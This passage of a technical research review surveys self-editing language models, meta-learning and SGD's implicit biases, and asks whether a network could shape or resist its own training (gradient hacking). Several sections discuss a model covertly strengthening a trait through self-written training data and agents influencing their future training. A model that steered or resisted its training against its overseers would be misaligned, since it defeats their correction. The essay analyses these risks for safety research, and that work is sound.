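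Once the model has written enough to fill a batch, it also learns from its own answers, as in Gao's nonstationary case. But the outer loop trains it on existing text, so it gets no reward for writing something that would change it in a useful way.

### Memories that change at different speeds

Tandon's model has some weights that change with every batch and others that stay fixed during use. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose a range of update speeds in between. They describe a model and its training as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own data and update rate. In their view, a standard language model uses only the two extremes, because its attention layers respond to every token while its MLP weights stay fixed after pretraining.

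The "continuum memory system" is a chain of MLP blocks, each of which adds up its error signals over a different number of tokens before changing its weights. If one block updates every 16 tokens and another every 1,024, the first changes 64 times for each change in the second. The fast block adapts quickly but also forgets quickly, and the slow one may still hold some of what the fast one has lost. In one version, each block meta-learns the starting weights of the next faster block, which returns to those weights when its stretch of text ends.

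A second component, which builds on the self-referential weight matrix, learns its own update rule. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the component to images, describes it as five linked memories. They store content, produce the keys and values used to look it up, and set the learning rate and how much the model retains. All of them change as the model reads, so one passage can affect how much the model learns from the next. Behrouz and colleagues combine this component with the continuum memory system in a model called HOPE, and report promising results on language modelling, continual learning and long texts.

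Giving a model this much control over its learning can be unstable. *VisionHOPE* had to limit the size of the self-modifications to make the method work on images. Some of these systems can also drift only so far, because what a model learns through test-time training is normally lost once the text is gone. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) tries to make such learning last. It transfers knowledge from the current text into weights that change more slowly, then trains the model on data it generates itself, a stage called "dreaming".

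### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

Test-time training prepares a model to learn from whatever text it is given. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to write the text it will learn from. Their method, SEAL, has the model produce a "self-edit" containing training data or instructions for the next update.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, reads a passage and writes a list of facts that follow from it. Ordinary fine-tuning on this list then changes a LoRA adapter, and the updated model answers questions without seeing the passage. The outer loop works as follows:

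1. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits.
2. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each one and scores the copy's answers, repeating this three times to reduce the effect of chance.
3. It keeps the self-edit that produced the best answers for each passage.
4. It fine-tunes the original model to write more self-edits like those 50.

After two rounds, accuracy on questions about new passages was 47.0 per cent, compared with 32.7 without any update, 33.5 after training on the passage alone, and 39.7 after training on the passage and facts the model wrote before the outer loop had trained it. Facts written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3. When the model learned 200 passages in one run, SEAL scored 43.8 per cent and the version without the outer loop scored 41.0. Most of the benefit in that test therefore came from writing out the facts rather than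 from learning which facts to write.

SEAL's outer loop rewards text according to its effect on a later version of the model. The gradient calculation treats this reward as a fixed number, so it leaves out how different starting weights would have responded to the same text. SEAL therefore learns what to write, while Tandon's method learns starting weights that respond well to text written by somebody else.

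A model trained with SEAL can also choose settings for its own training. In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights had to solve grid puzzles from a few examples. Its self-edit specified how to vary the examples, what learning rate to use and how many passes to make through the data. After the outer loop had trained the model, its self-edits led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts, up from 8 of 40 before. A human-designed configuration solved all eight test puzzles, but Zweiger and colleagues had chosen those puzzles because suitable settings could solve them. The model could protect its weights from any change by choosing a learning rate of zero, but it solved none of these puzzles without an update, so that choice would earn no reward.

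### Forgetting, and choosing which layers to change

SEAL's reward doesn't count what an update makes the model forget. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model eight passages in a row, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried a sequence of 100 passages and added a penalty for forgetting in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*. Like SEAL, their method, SCoL, uses Qwen2.5-7B, but a frozen model writes the facts in advance and the model being trained names up to ten of its 28 layers to update.

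During meta-training, SCoL tries ten such choices for each passage. It scores each one by the accuracy gained on the new passage minus the accuracy lost on earlier ones, and keeps the best update. The updated model then makes the choices for the next passage. After 50 passages, the outer loop goes back to the weights from the start of the sequence and trains them to make the high-scoring choices more likely. This setup is close to an ANML experiment with exposed gates, because the updates can change the part of the model that determines where they go.

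The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on each passage just after the model learned it, then on the earlier passages after it had learned the whole sequence.

| Method | New passage | Earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| SEAL | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Always update the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |
| SCoL without the forgetting penalty | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| SCoL | 35.4 | 20.5 |

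The penalty clearly helped, but a fixed rule about which layers to update preserved almost as much. The learned choices mainly helped the model learn new passages. Even with SCoL, the model was worse at answering questions about the earlier passages than if it had never studied them.

The selection mechanism seems to have stayed useful over the sequence, since SCoL's average accuracy on new passages was well above the fixed rule's. But SCoL's reward didn't involve a tradeoff between preserving the mechanism and lowering the loss. It scored each choice only on its immediate gain and the forgetting it caused, not on whether it improved later choices.

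Other projects extend this approach. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model propose templates for its self-edits. In *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026), the model writes practice examples for a task and a scorer sets how much each one counts. The outer loop trains both the model and the scorer to improve the model's performance after the update. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) meta-learns starting weights so that a few gradient steps on a set of reasoning attempts help the model write a better final solution.

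These methods seem to have remained largely in research. In 2025, Behrouz and colleagues described language models as largely static after deployment, and a 2026 paper on self-editing still describes the usual practice as training a model once and freezing it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) identifies one obstacle: many designs need a model trained specifically for them. It offers a version that works with existing models and raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a long-document test by 5.6 percentage points.

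### When an outer loop rewards influence by accident

SEAL's developers want the model's outputs to affect its future training. An outer loop can also encourage such influence when nobody intends it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, and say that an incentive to cause it is "hidden" from a learner that behaves as if the incentive weren't there.

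In one of two very simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 next time. Predicting slightly over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but lets the learner predict the first number perfectly at the next step. This lowers the total error over time if the first number's variance is normally above 0.25. Plain SGD doesn't learn to do this, because it reduces only the current error, which pulls both predictions towards 0.

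In the other test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's current reward by ½ but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −½. The researchers trained the agent only on its immediate reward, so they wanted it to defect.

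They then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly changes everyone's learning rates. In both tests its official job was to tune the learning rate, but it also copied the learners' weights. It used the same measure of success as the inner loop:

| Test | What the inner loop rewarded | What the outer loop rewarded | Unwanted way to do better |
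|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | Low error on the current prediction | Low error on the last step of each interval | Predict over 0.5 to make the next target easier |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Reward for the current move | Reward on the last step of each interval | Cooperate to get a better next step |
| News recommendation | Predicting the user's current click | Accuracy at predicting clicks | Change users' interests, or which users return |

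The SGD learners in the first two tests often used the unwanted method when there was an outer loop, especially if the population was large and the intervals were short, but almost never used it otherwise.

This happened even when each interval lasted a single step, so the outer loop measured only an immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it is more likely to be in the better row of the table, which is why the outer loop copies it. With a different outer loop, which adjusted the agent to increase its total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

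Some ordinary training also failed the test. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, although it had no outer loop and counted only immediate rewards. Its present and previous moves tended to match, so it overestimated the value of cooperating. Training only on immediate rewards therefore does not always hide the incentive.

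The third test simulated news readers whose interests shifted towards the articles they saw, and who visited more or less often depending on how much they liked them. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more, and sped up changes in both their interests and the mix of readers. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer loop caused more change when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was below. The researchers had built these effects on readers into the simulation, so the test shows that an outer loop can increase them but doesn't measure their size on real platforms.

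Moving learners between copies of the environment largely solved the problem in the two simple tests. When a learner made the next step easier, another learner got the benefit, so the first gained little advantage in the outer loop. Moving learners didn't work well for the news recommender.

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma can't have planned any of this. In the population-based runs, each agent's entire policy was a single number that set its chance of defecting. The outer loop selected agents whose behaviour happened to improve their future data, without any agent representing that future. The experiments are therefore good evidence that adding an outer loop can lead agents to influence their later training data, but not that a network can exert that influence through its own reasoning.

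### What a model with its own aim would need

SEAL comes closer to such reasoning because its model reads a passage and writes the text that its next update will train it on. The outer loop teaches the model to shape its training, but only by rewarding correct answers to the trainers' questions. To serve an aim of its own, a model would have to use this skill for something the reward doesn't measure, and keep doing so while the outer loop continued to train it.

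SEAL's reward leaves some room for a model to strengthen an unrelated trait in itself, because two self-edits that teach a passage equally well get the same score even if one also contains sentences that strengthen the trait. The outer loop would discourage those sentences only if they lowered accuracy, but it wouldn't encourage them either. The model would already need to have the aim of strengthening the trait, know which sentences would do so, and include them for that reason. The aim would also have to survive the model's own updates, which damaged much of its earlier knowledge in the test with 100 passages.

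Models may be able to work out some useful changes without an outer loop. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, had models write practice questions and answers to protect their existing abilities during fine-tuning. A model with four billion weights also chose which two of four familiar tasks to practise. When it was told what the new task was, it kept 95.7 per cent of its previously correct answers on other tasks, compared with 92.9 per cent with tasks chosen at random. Two smaller models did no better with their own choices than with random ones.

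Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-weight model access to a copy of itself. The model could inspect the copy's weights and activations, write new values with Python code and test the result on practice problems, but the software stopped it from using gradients. In five of eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit. The best of the other three edits raised accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, and fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. A nine-billion-weight model, given the same task, lowered its own accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) repeats the process over generations, with each edited model writing the next edit, but keeps an edit only if it improves results on new problems.

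These experiments suggest that some models can predict which changes to their data or weights will help them, at least well enough to raise their test scores. But the researchers chose the goal each time and gave the model the means to act on it. They didn't test whether a model would use this ability for a goal nobody had given it.

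## Whether ordinary training selects for how a network responds to later updates

In meta-learning, an outer loop favors weights that perform well after later updates. Plain SGD has no such loop. Each step lowers the loss on the current batch, and the update rule doesn't measure how the network will respond to the next one. Ordinary training can still change how a network learns. One effect follows from the mathematics of taking two SGD steps in a row, and researchers have found others in trained networks that nobody designed to have them.

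The implications of these effects for a network that might protect a goal depend on whether the effects are general, changing how fast the network learns everything, or selective, changing how fast it learns only some things.

### What a second step adds

Suppose SGD takes a step on batch 1 and then a step on batch 2. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two batches' losses at the starting weights θ, and let H₁ and H₂ be the Hessians there. The first step moves the weights by −ηg₁, which changes the gradient for batch 2 by about −ηH₂g₁. Leaving out terms in η³, the weights after both steps are

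θ − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₂g₁.

If the batches come in the other order, the last term is η²H₁g₂. Trainers usually shuffle their data, so both orders are equally likely. The average of the two last terms is

½η²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = ½η²∇(g₁·g₂),

by the product rule.

A small step on batch 1 changes the loss on batch 2 by about −ηg₁·g₂, so g₁·g₂ measures how much a step on one batch lowers the loss on the other. The extra term has a plus sign, so it moves the weights towards larger values of g₁·g₂. Compared with one combined step on both batches, SGD therefore slightly favours weights at which learning from one batch also helps with the other.

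*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) uses this expansion to explain why its simple meta-learning method, Reptile, works. Reptile trains on one task for several steps, then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result. MAML's exact gradient contains the same term. Relative to the ordinary gradient, the term is four times as strong in MAML as in two plain SGD steps, so a deliberate outer loop amplifies a weak effect already present in SGD.

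When the two gradients agree and the loss has curvature λ in their direction, the extra movement is about ηλ/2 times the ordinary movement, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.001 and λ = 10, the ratio is 0.5%. Nichol and colleagues show that the ratio is proportional to the learning rate and to the number of steps minus one, but their approximation holds only while the learning rate times the number of steps is small.

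The earlier network with two hidden units and a weight c shows the effect of this term. Its hidden units compute x₁ + cx₂ and x₂, so c determines how much training on the input (1, 0) changes the output on (0, 1). Both outgoing weights and c start at 0, the target is 1 on both inputs, and the learning rate is 0.1. If SGD trains on (1, 0) first, the first outgoing weight rises to 0.1. The loss on (0, 1) then has a nonzero gradient with respect to c, and the next step raises c to 0.01. In the other order, c stays at 0. The average over the two orders is 0.005, which is exactly the value of ½η²∇(g₁·g₂) for this weight.

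With c at 0.005, another step on (1, 0) would raise the output on (1, 0) by nearly 0.1 and the output on (0, 1) by at most about 0.0005. If the target on (0, 1) were −1 instead, c would move to −0.005, and learning about one input would again help with the other. In both cases training connects the examples to suit their targets and does not protect either output from change.

### The penalty on large gradients

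SGD appears to favour different things depending on the procedure we compare it with. This table compares four ways of training the same network on the two examples. The last column gives the direction in which SGD, averaged over batch orders, differs from the other procedures.

| Procedure | Change in c | SGD's extra movement |
|---|---|---|
| One step on the sum of the losses | 0 | Towards larger g₁·g₂ |
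| Two steps on the average loss | 0.0024 | Towards smaller ‖g₁ − g₂‖² |
| Gradient flow on the average loss, for the same total time | 0.0045 | Towards smaller ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² |
| SGD, one step on each example | 0.005 | None |

Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, changes c almost as much as SGD does. If it continues until both outputs are correct, c reaches about 0.21. Ordinary descent therefore produces most of the shared connection, although a single large step does not produce it. Unlike gradient flow, SGD also has a bias toward small gradients.

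Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived this preference for full-batch gradient descent. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by −ηg + ½η²Hg, again leaving out terms in η³, because the gradient changes along the way. A gradient step moves them by −ηg. The missing piece has the same effect as following gradient flow on a slightly different loss,

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

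The added term penalizes large gradients. It arises because gradient descent takes steps of finite size, not because anyone writes it into the loss. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), which tries to recover the term numerically, stresses that it appears only when gradient descent is compared with gradient flow. A full-batch step is exactly −ηg, so comparing the step with −ηg shows no added term.

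Barrett and Dherin illustrate the penalty with a two-weight network whose output is abx. When x is 1, the penalty equals (η/2)(a² + b²)L, where η is the learning rate and L is the loss, so at any given loss it is lower for smaller weights. If the weights start at 2 and 0.5 and the target is 3, they end near 2.33 and 1.29 under gradient flow, but near 2.29 and 1.31 under gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. The penalty moves the weights slightly along the curve ab = 3, towards the point where they are equal.

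For shuffled SGD, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, averaged over all orders of the batches in one pass through the data. They found that the penalty applies to each batch's gradient separately:

L + (η/4m)Σ‖gₖ‖²,

where m is the number of batches and gₖ is the gradient for batch k. This is the full-batch penalty plus a penalty on disagreement between the batches. A network can reduce disagreement by making its gradients point the same way or by making them all shorter, so less disagreement doesn't always mean more shared learning.

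Full-batch training and SGD behave differently when the data conflict. Suppose half the batches have a target output of 2 for the two-weight network and the other half have a target of 4. At a = 3 and b = 1 the output is 3, so the average gradient is zero and full-batch training leaves the weights unchanged. SGD keeps changing them because the gradient on each batch is not zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step changes b by about 0.03. Over a pair of opposite steps the changes nearly cancel, but on average a falls by about 0.0003 and b by 0.0001. Later steps bring the product ab back towards 3, so the weights move very slowly along the curve ab = 3 towards a = b ≈ 1.73.

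The slide is slow because each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r is the residual. Halving a² − b² takes more than 6,000 steps. The slide also slows later learning. To first order, a step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which falls from 10 to 6, so by the end the network responds to any later example about 40 per cent more slowly. This is a mild form of resistance, and it doesn't depend on what the example teaches.

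How much this matters in real training is less clear. The part of the penalty that comes from disagreement grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Smith and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier by adding the penalty to the loss. The learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was then the same as the one that gave the best training accuracy, whereas it was 16 times as high without the added penalty. This suggests that the penalty accounts for much of the benefit of large learning rates in that network.

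Another experiment used several small steps on each batch before moving to the next, which weakens the penalty. Taking sixteen steps per batch instead of one lowered the best test accuracy from 93.5 to 88.8 per cent. But these experiments measured accuracy on new images, not how the trained network would respond to a new task.

The theory also assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. It doesn't cover learning rates close to the point where training becomes unstable. The formulas above are for plain gradient steps, but developers often use Adam. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) repeats the analysis for Adam and a related optimizer, RMSProp.

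The full-batch penalty would not push a network out of a resistant minimum it had already reached, because Barrett and Dherin proved that local minima of the original loss remain local minima of the modified one. The SGD penalty can shift a minimum if the batches' gradients still differ there, as in the example with targets of 2 and 4, but it vanishes where the network fits every batch exactly. Both penalties depend only on the current training data, so SGD can favour weights that respond well to that data, but it uses no information about how trainers might later want to change the network.

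### Language models that absorb some statements more than others

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that a network can still apply what it learned about its training data to new data. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions and answers about 4,000 famous people, replacing each name with a random alias.

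The training data also contained "definitions", separate lines made up of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was one of two random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, so if one said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag always gave the wrong person.

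In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions about them. All of these definitions were correct, whichever tag they carried. When the model was then asked about the new aliases, it did better on those defined with the reliable tag. How much it had learned from a definition therefore depended on the tag, a meaningless string in front of the definition.

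Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary fine-tuning produced, on its own, the kind of weights that MAML searches for. They describe the differences as "small but significant" and repeated the main experiment with 20 random seeds. The gap between the tags was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life.

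In both stages, the training loss on the definitions was practically the same for the two tags, so the model learned to predict the unreliable lines just as well as the reliable ones. However, how far that learning spread to the model's answers depended on the tag. The tag therefore changed how the update affected the rest of the model's behaviour, much as c did in the network with two hidden units, but didn't block the update.

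The strength of the effect depended on how informative the tags were. The model ignored the tags when each was right half the time. When the reliable tag was right for 95 per cent of the people and the unreliable tag was wrong for 95 per cent, the model relied on the tags more than on the evidence. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though its training questions contradicted the false ones.

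On direct questions about names, the model did best with definitions that carried a third tag it had never seen before, next best with the reliable tag, and worst with the unreliable one. The researchers say they are unsure why the new tag did best. The result doesn't fit the simple explanation that the first stage taught the model to absorb more from the reliable tag. That stage may have mainly taught the model what to discount. When the researchers trained on both stages' data at once, however, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

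### How general the effect is, and what causes it

Among Pythia models, implicit meta-learning first became noticeable at one billion weights. It also appeared in Llama-2-7B and larger versions of GPT-Neo, but on a harder set of questions about films and books, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it. The researchers list T5-3B, which has a different architecture, among the successful replications, but the results in their appendix are less convincing. In one T5 test, accuracy was falling as the gap appeared, and another showed no visible effect.

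The effect doesn't require pretraining. A small transformer trained from scratch on a puzzle about sets of numbers showed it weakly, and so did an image classifier trained on grids of handwritten digits, if it had at least 50 aliases. But the effect does depend on the form of the data. In the language experiments, it was clear only when the name came last in the definition. In the number puzzle, adding more training questions per alias made the definitions irrelevant, and the effect disappeared.

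To explain their results, Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered the preference for aligned gradients. Perhaps the first stage leads to weights where the gradient for a reliable definition points the same way as the gradients for the related questions. They measured this for the new aliases after the first stage, before the model had seen any of their definitions, in three ways:

- The cosine of the angle between the gradients was larger for the reliable tag, as predicted.
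- The inner product, which also depends on the gradients' lengths, was larger too.
- The squared distance between the gradients was the same for both tags or larger for the reliable one, which is the opposite of the prediction.

The researchers attribute the last result to the longer gradients of the reliable definitions. That explanation is plausible, but squared distance is the measure most closely related to the disagreement that SGD penalizes. The first two results also come close to restating the finding. If a step on a definition improves the answer to a question, the gradients for the definition and the question must have a positive inner product, at least for small steps. Finding a positive inner product therefore confirms that the weights respond selectively, but it doesn't show why training reached those weights.

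The researchers also varied the batch size, because larger batches weaken SGD's penalty on disagreement. The effect shrank as batches grew and nearly vanished when one batch contained almost all the data. However, the model's general performance also fell, so the researchers don't consider the test conclusive. With a smaller model, the trend showed signs of reversing at the smallest batch sizes.

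Their other hypothesis is that the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, and learns to retrieve the reliable kind when it answers questions. New definitions would then be stored in the way associated with their tag, so the model would more readily retrieve those whose tag had marked reliable definitions. This explanation needs no second-order term, because ordinary gradient steps in the first stage reinforce the use of reliable definitions to answer the training questions.

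To test this, the researchers tried to read the tag from the model's internal activations while it answered a question. They did no better than chance with the standard word order, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The model is therefore unlikely to recall each alias's tag and then use it to determine whether to rely on the definition. It could still have learned to retrieve only what it stored with the reliable tag.

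*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this behaviour as inference, in which the model works out from its training data that a source is reliable and then uses what that source says. It also cites similar findings by Berglund and colleagues. The paper offers no new test of the earlier results and doesn't explain how gradient steps produce the inference.

Implicit meta-learning comes closest to self-shaping of the effects seen in ordinary training. The model's weights determine what a later update does, and they favour one identifiable outcome over another. But this preference reduced the training loss when it arose. The model learned to discount statements that had been useless for predicting answers, and didn't learn to favour any particular answer. Discounting a statement also wouldn't stop trainers from changing an answer by training on it directly.

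For this to be harmful, corrections would have to arrive in a form that the model had learned to treat as unreliable earlier in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to treat misleading sources as reliable if widespread data appear to support them. They also speculate that a model might learn principles of reasoning from text, such as cooperating with future copies of itself, and accept a worse score now to make later examples easier. Their experiments used artificial data and tested neither possibility.

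### Documents that return before their turn

The order of the training data can also affect how a network responds to updates. When a network trains on one document after another, its loss on the earlier ones normally rises. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, trained language models on news articles in a repeated fixed order. In one experiment, a Pythia model with one billion weights went through a sequence of 100 articles five times, taking ten gradient steps on each article every time.

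During the second round, the loss on article 1 rose until about article 60 and then began to fall, although article 1 hadn't come up again. By the time it did, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that round. The other articles showed the same pattern, which Yang and colleagues call anticipatory recovery. When they shuffled the articles in each round, the loss kept rising until the article returned.

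Larger models recovered more, with a sharp increase between 160 million and 410 million weights. Models that started from random weights also recovered, though less than pretrained ones. Versions of the one-billion-weight architecture showed noticeable recovery only with a width of at least 512 and at least eight transformer blocks (the repeated groups of layers in a language model). This table gives the average loss on each article just before the model trained on it, from the second round on.

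| Weights in the model | Fixed order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

The fixed order helped every model, but the smallest one least. Taking more gradient steps per article and using the Adam optimizer strengthened the recovery. Longer articles, frozen layers and random changes to the text weakened it. In general, the better a model fitted each article before moving on, the more it recovered. Some image models also showed the effect.

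Articles that are neighbours in the sequence come to have similar internal representations, so training on one helps with the others nearby. The evidence favours this simpler explanation over the one that "anticipatory" suggests, which is that the model predicts which article is coming. Training on article 2 helps with article 1 nearly as much as the reverse, which we would expect from the product g₁·g₂ but not from a model that had learned to predict the next article.

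Yang and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a small model with one fast part and one slow part. The fast part w adjusts completely to each task. The slow part assigns each task i a position zᵢ, and moves it a little towards the current w before w adjusts. Since w still holds the position of the previous task, in the simplest version each step does

zᵢ ← zᵢ + α(zᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ).

Each task moves towards the one before it, and the first task moves towards the last. Repeating this smooths out differences between neighbours fastest, so the tasks' positions gradually form a loop. If 100 tasks lie evenly around a circle, the loss on task 1 is highest when training reaches the opposite side, then falls as the model travels round the circle back towards task 1. Ten tasks before task 1 returns, the loss is down to about a tenth of its peak.

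With this effect, a training step helps nearby articles more than distant ones, but the order of the data determines which articles those are. The effect also makes forgotten material easier to recover rather than protecting anything from change. Yang and colleagues also found something closer to resistance to change. With each round, the model's internal representation of article 1 changed less when it trained on other articles. This may be partly because the model was converging. As its losses on all the articles fell, its gradients would have shrunk and changed everything less.

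Their small model doesn't explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in image models, and they varied the training conditions in only one basic setting. Most language-model training shuffles its data and uses each document about once, so the conditions for anticipatory recovery rarely arise.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

Long training can also make a network hard to train on anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in several kinds of network, none of which they had designed to resist training.

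In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, then another pair, and so on for thousands of tasks of similar difficulty. On early tasks it classified up to 88 per cent of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, or worse, at every learning rate shown. The pattern held for many architectures and optimizers, though performance began to drop at different times.

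The researchers added five classes at a time to a more modern image classifier until it had 100, and at each stage compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first but hurt after 40 classes, and by the end the first network's accuracy was 5 per cent lower. That network kept training on all its old classes, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

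In reinforcement learning, an agent's own behaviour changes its data, so learning can fail even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about three million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every episode.

Inside these networks, many units had become dormant and the rest had become more alike. In the ant experiments, the weights also kept growing. Dormancy tends to build up because dead ReLU units receive no gradient. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites competing explanations, including dormant units, changes in the curvature of the loss, and curvature combined with gradient noise.

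Loss of plasticity shows that ordinary training can produce weights that resist later training, but the resistance is general. Dohare and colleagues measured it by how badly the networks learned new tasks, including harmless ones. Nor does a network in this state necessarily keep its old behaviour, since their simulated ant lost its ability to walk. Hubinger's gradient hacker would need to resist particular updates while keeping its existing behaviour.

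It's also uncertain how far the result applies to large language models, which Dohare and colleagues say would cost too much to study systematically. In their tests on scrambled images of digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, though even the largest lost some. The researchers also say that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks, and a language model that goes through pretraining and a few rounds of fine-tuning changes task far fewer times than a network that learns thousands in a row.

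Trainers can also counteract loss of plasticity. A penalty on large weights often helped, while Adam, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and normalization made the problem worse. The most effective remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally gives the least-used units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. In the 100-class experiment, it reset about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates and eliminated the loss of plasticity.

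The method measures how much a unit is used by multiplying the size of its output by the size of its outgoing weights. A ReLU unit that is always off scores zero, so it would be among the first replaced. If a hidden part of a network could affect the output only through such a unit, as in the case described by Goldwasser and colleagues, replacing the unit would disconnect that part from the output. The method would be less likely to remove a goal that directed the network's behaviour throughout training, because the units that carried it would be in constant use.

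## Whether ordinary training could reach the engineered weights

Loss of plasticity shows that ordinary training can produce weights that resist later training, but that resistance is general. Most of the hand-built networks with more selective resistance were presented without a test of whether SGD would find them. For some simpler kinds of bad solution, researchers have both built the weights and checked which starting points lead to them.

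### Starting from random labels

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) looked for starting weights from which SGD would fit the training images perfectly but do badly on new ones. They copied each training image several times, blanked out random pixels in every copy and gave each copy a random label. Then they trained a network from ordinary random weights until it had memorized these labels. This procedure requires the images but not their true labels, so whoever prepares the starting weights doesn't need to know the loss that later training will use.

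They then trained the network on the true labels. The table gives the percentage of new images that ResNet18 classified correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Every network in the table classified at least 99.99 per cent of the training images correctly.

| Training on the true labels | From a random start | From the memorized start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
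| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With momentum, which carries part of each step into the next | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With randomly cropped and flipped images | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Any two of the three additions brought the gap below one percentage point. The pattern held for four architectures and four datasets. On CIFAR-100, plain SGD lost up to 40 per cent. Memorizing more copies of each image made plain SGD do worse but had no effect on training with all three additions.

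Plain SGD moved the weights from the memorized start by only about a fifth of their final size. With all three additions, they moved 12.4 times their final size. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that the additions reshape the landscape and drive the network out of the bad region. But part of this movement is shrinkage. The weights could move that far only if they started at least 11 times as large as they ended, and a penalty on large weights would shrink them whatever the landscape looked like.

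The network with the memorized start learned the true labels about as fast as one with random weights, so the memorized start didn't make it resist training. The memorized start affected how the network handled images outside the training set, which SGD couldn't correct because the loss didn't cover them. Gao's dormant harmful routine would also have to survive on inputs the loss doesn't cover. But the additions to training that removed the memorized start's effect are ordinary practice, and Liu and colleagues note that an unusually large learning rate might remove it too.

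SGD itself produced the memorized starting weights, which were about as far from random weights as a good solution is. SGD can therefore reach these weights easily if somebody chooses the data. Developers train language models in stages, and each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so influence over the data in one stage could affect the result of the next.

### Local minima copied from a weaker network

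Liu and colleagues' solutions have a perfect training score. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) built solutions with a bad training score that SGD still can't leave. They proved that a ReLU network has a local minimum where its outputs on the training data match those of the best linear model.

A network with one hidden unit shows how this works. Let it be

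f(x) = b + v·ReLU(wx + c),

with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 0, 0 and 1. It fits these perfectly with w = 2, c = −1, v = 1 and b = 0. Now start it at w = 1, c = 10, v = 0.5 and b = −14/3. The bias of 10 keeps ReLU's input positive on every example, so the network computes the straight line ⅓ + x/2. This is the best straight line for the three points. Any small change to the weights gives another straight line, which can't fit better, so all four slopes are zero and the loss stays at 0.028.

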